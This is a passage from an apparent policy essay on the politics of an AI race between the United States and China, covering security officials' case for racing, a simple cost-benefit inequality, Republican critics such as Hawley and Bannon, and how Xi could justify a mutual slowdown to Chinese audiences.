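Officials who oppose a slowdown usually argue that losing the AI race would be more dangerous than competing in it. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needs "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Trump went further at the signing of the accord, saying that the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place.

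Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the fuller argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to automate AI research, which could quickly turn a small lead into a large one and give the leading country a decisive military advantage. He argues that China would not stop if America did, and that a close race would leave neither country time for safety. Racing now, in his view, would let the United States build a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. Trump made a simpler version of the argument in Ireland when he said that winning would help deal with the risks.

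The case depends on four judgements. Let *a* be the amount by which an American pause raises the chance that China takes the lead, and *R* the harm if it does. Let *b* be the amount by which racing raises the chance that people lose control of AI, and *L* the harm from that. Racing is the safer choice if

*a* × *R* > *b* × *L*

Suppose a pause raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 percentage points, and racing raises the chance of losing control of AI by 4 points. Racing is then safer unless losing control would be more than 7.5 times as harmful as a Chinese lead. Someone who fears human extinction will think it would be, but someone who considers extinction far-fetched, or who thinks a Chinese lead could end American independence, will not.

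If China paused too, and inspectors could catch most cheating, *a* might fall to 5 points. Racing would then be safer only if losing control were less than 1.25 times as harmful as a Chinese lead. A security official can therefore oppose a pause by America alone and support a verified mutual one without changing their view of China.

Other security specialists think racing invites conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI would have reason to sabotage the rival's projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. If they are right, a faster American programme could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They still want the United States to compete with China, including through chips and military technology, so they are not endorsing a general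 pause.

Officials' jobs may make them weigh these risks unevenly. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and another member of the force, Emil Michael, is responsible for keeping American military technology ahead. A third, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. An intelligence chief would clearly be blamed for missing a Chinese breakthrough, while others would be blamed first for an accident at an American company. This suggests that officials would be quicker than voters to punish a president for falling behind, though it doesn't make the security case wrong.

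They could also help a president justify stepping back. Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, which he thinks is a reason to "get your arms around it" (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*). If his report in early 2027 recommended limits on the most capable systems, Trump could cite new information backed by security experts, a reason much like the one that worked in the 2014 experiment. If the report instead stressed the need to be first, opponents of a later pause could quote it.

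### Republicans who reject the race

Some prominent Republicans do not accept that national security requires unrestricted AI development. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to government testing before release. Earlier that year, Hawley had proposed cutting off American cooperation with China on AI. Like many voters in the AI Policy Institute's surveys, he wants to be tougher on both American companies and China.

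Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has gone further. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and other populists distrust the AI industry because they think it gives a few billionaires power over workers, families and the state. They see little benefit in beating China if the winners are companies they regard as hostile to ordinary Americans.

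Some of the criticism from Trump's side has little to do with restraining AI. On 28 November, he wrote that the head of the financial regulator would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. The Fox News analyst Brit Hume and the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene both objected, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026). They were defending free speech, and someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible could have made the same complaint.

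If Saunders is right, even a few dissenting Republicans could matter, because voters can't dismiss criticism from a president's own party as partisan. Hawley and Bannon can therefore do Trump more political damage over racing than Democrats can. They could also protect him if he changed course, because an accusation of surrender would be less convincing if two well-known China hawks rejected it.

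So far they have had more success blocking policies than enacting them. Hawley helped defeat the 2025 attempt to block state AI rules, but his bill on testing has not become law. Neither man can offer Trump much in return for a pause, whereas Johnson controls legislation until January and investors can offer money. A president who wanted to please the whole Republican coalition would probably do roughly what Trump has done, talking about victory while asking companies to supervise themselves.

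Security officials can also push against Trump's preference for good relations with Xi. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the administration tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China. The Treasury and State departments helped write the new rules, and the Straits Times report on the chip dispute links the rules to divisions inside the administration. If officials can tighten policy so close to a summit, they could also obstruct an agreement with China on a joint AI slowdown, for instance by insisting on inspections that China won't accept.

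### Who could punish Beijing

Senior members of the Communist Party and the armed forces are best placed to punish Xi for restraint. In Weeks's scheme, party leaders in a one-party state like China can impose audience costs because they have their own positions and can combine against a leader. But Xi ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has removed many senior officials and generals. In *Overreach* (2023), Susan Shirk argues that officials under Xi compete to show loyalty and avoid telling him unwelcome things. If so, China has moved towards the personal rule under which Weeks expects audience costs to be low.

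If fewer people could object, Xi would find it easier to step back, but his promises would be harder to trust. An American negotiator might fear that Xi could cancel a pause as easily as he agreed to it. The party congress due in 2027 could show whether other leaders still limit him, though outsiders will see only the result.

Chinese public opinion may matter too, because a government without elections still has reason to fear protest, and rivals within the party could use public anger. In *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston used a survey experiment in China, about a confrontation over disputed islands, to look for ways the government could back down without losing much approval. The government lost less approval when it stressed China's peaceful identity, pointed to the economic cost of conflict, accepted mediation by the United Nations, or used economic sanctions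 instead of force. Backing down in response to an American military threat did not limit the loss in the same way.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found more mixed results in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. Approval of restraint also rose when the government presented it as preparation for future success.

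These results suggest that Beijing could slow frontier AI with fairly little political damage if it could choose how to explain the decision. China's main public goal is to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The date makes this promise more precise than most, but "innovation" can mean many things. China already puts more weight than the United States on using AI in industry and on models that anyone can download, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The government could therefore restrict the most powerful systems, build more robots and still say it had kept its promise.

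Xi's public statements would also support such an explanation. In July he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). A Chinese leader who joined a mutual slowdown could present it as proof of responsibility. Like Trump, Xi has avoided clearly ruling out either racing or restraint.

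American pressure could remove that advantage. If China slowed down soon after Washington tightened chip controls, party rivals could say that Xi had given in, and the islands experiment suggests that the public would find this harder to forgive. The same controls that might help an American president defend a pause at home could make it harder for Xi to join one. But the islands are a much older and more emotional issue than AI, so the Chinese public may care less about a retreat from frontier models than either experiment implies. Party officials, generals and companies whose budgets depend on AI would notice sooner, and they could resist by carrying out the policy slowly without challenging Xi in public.
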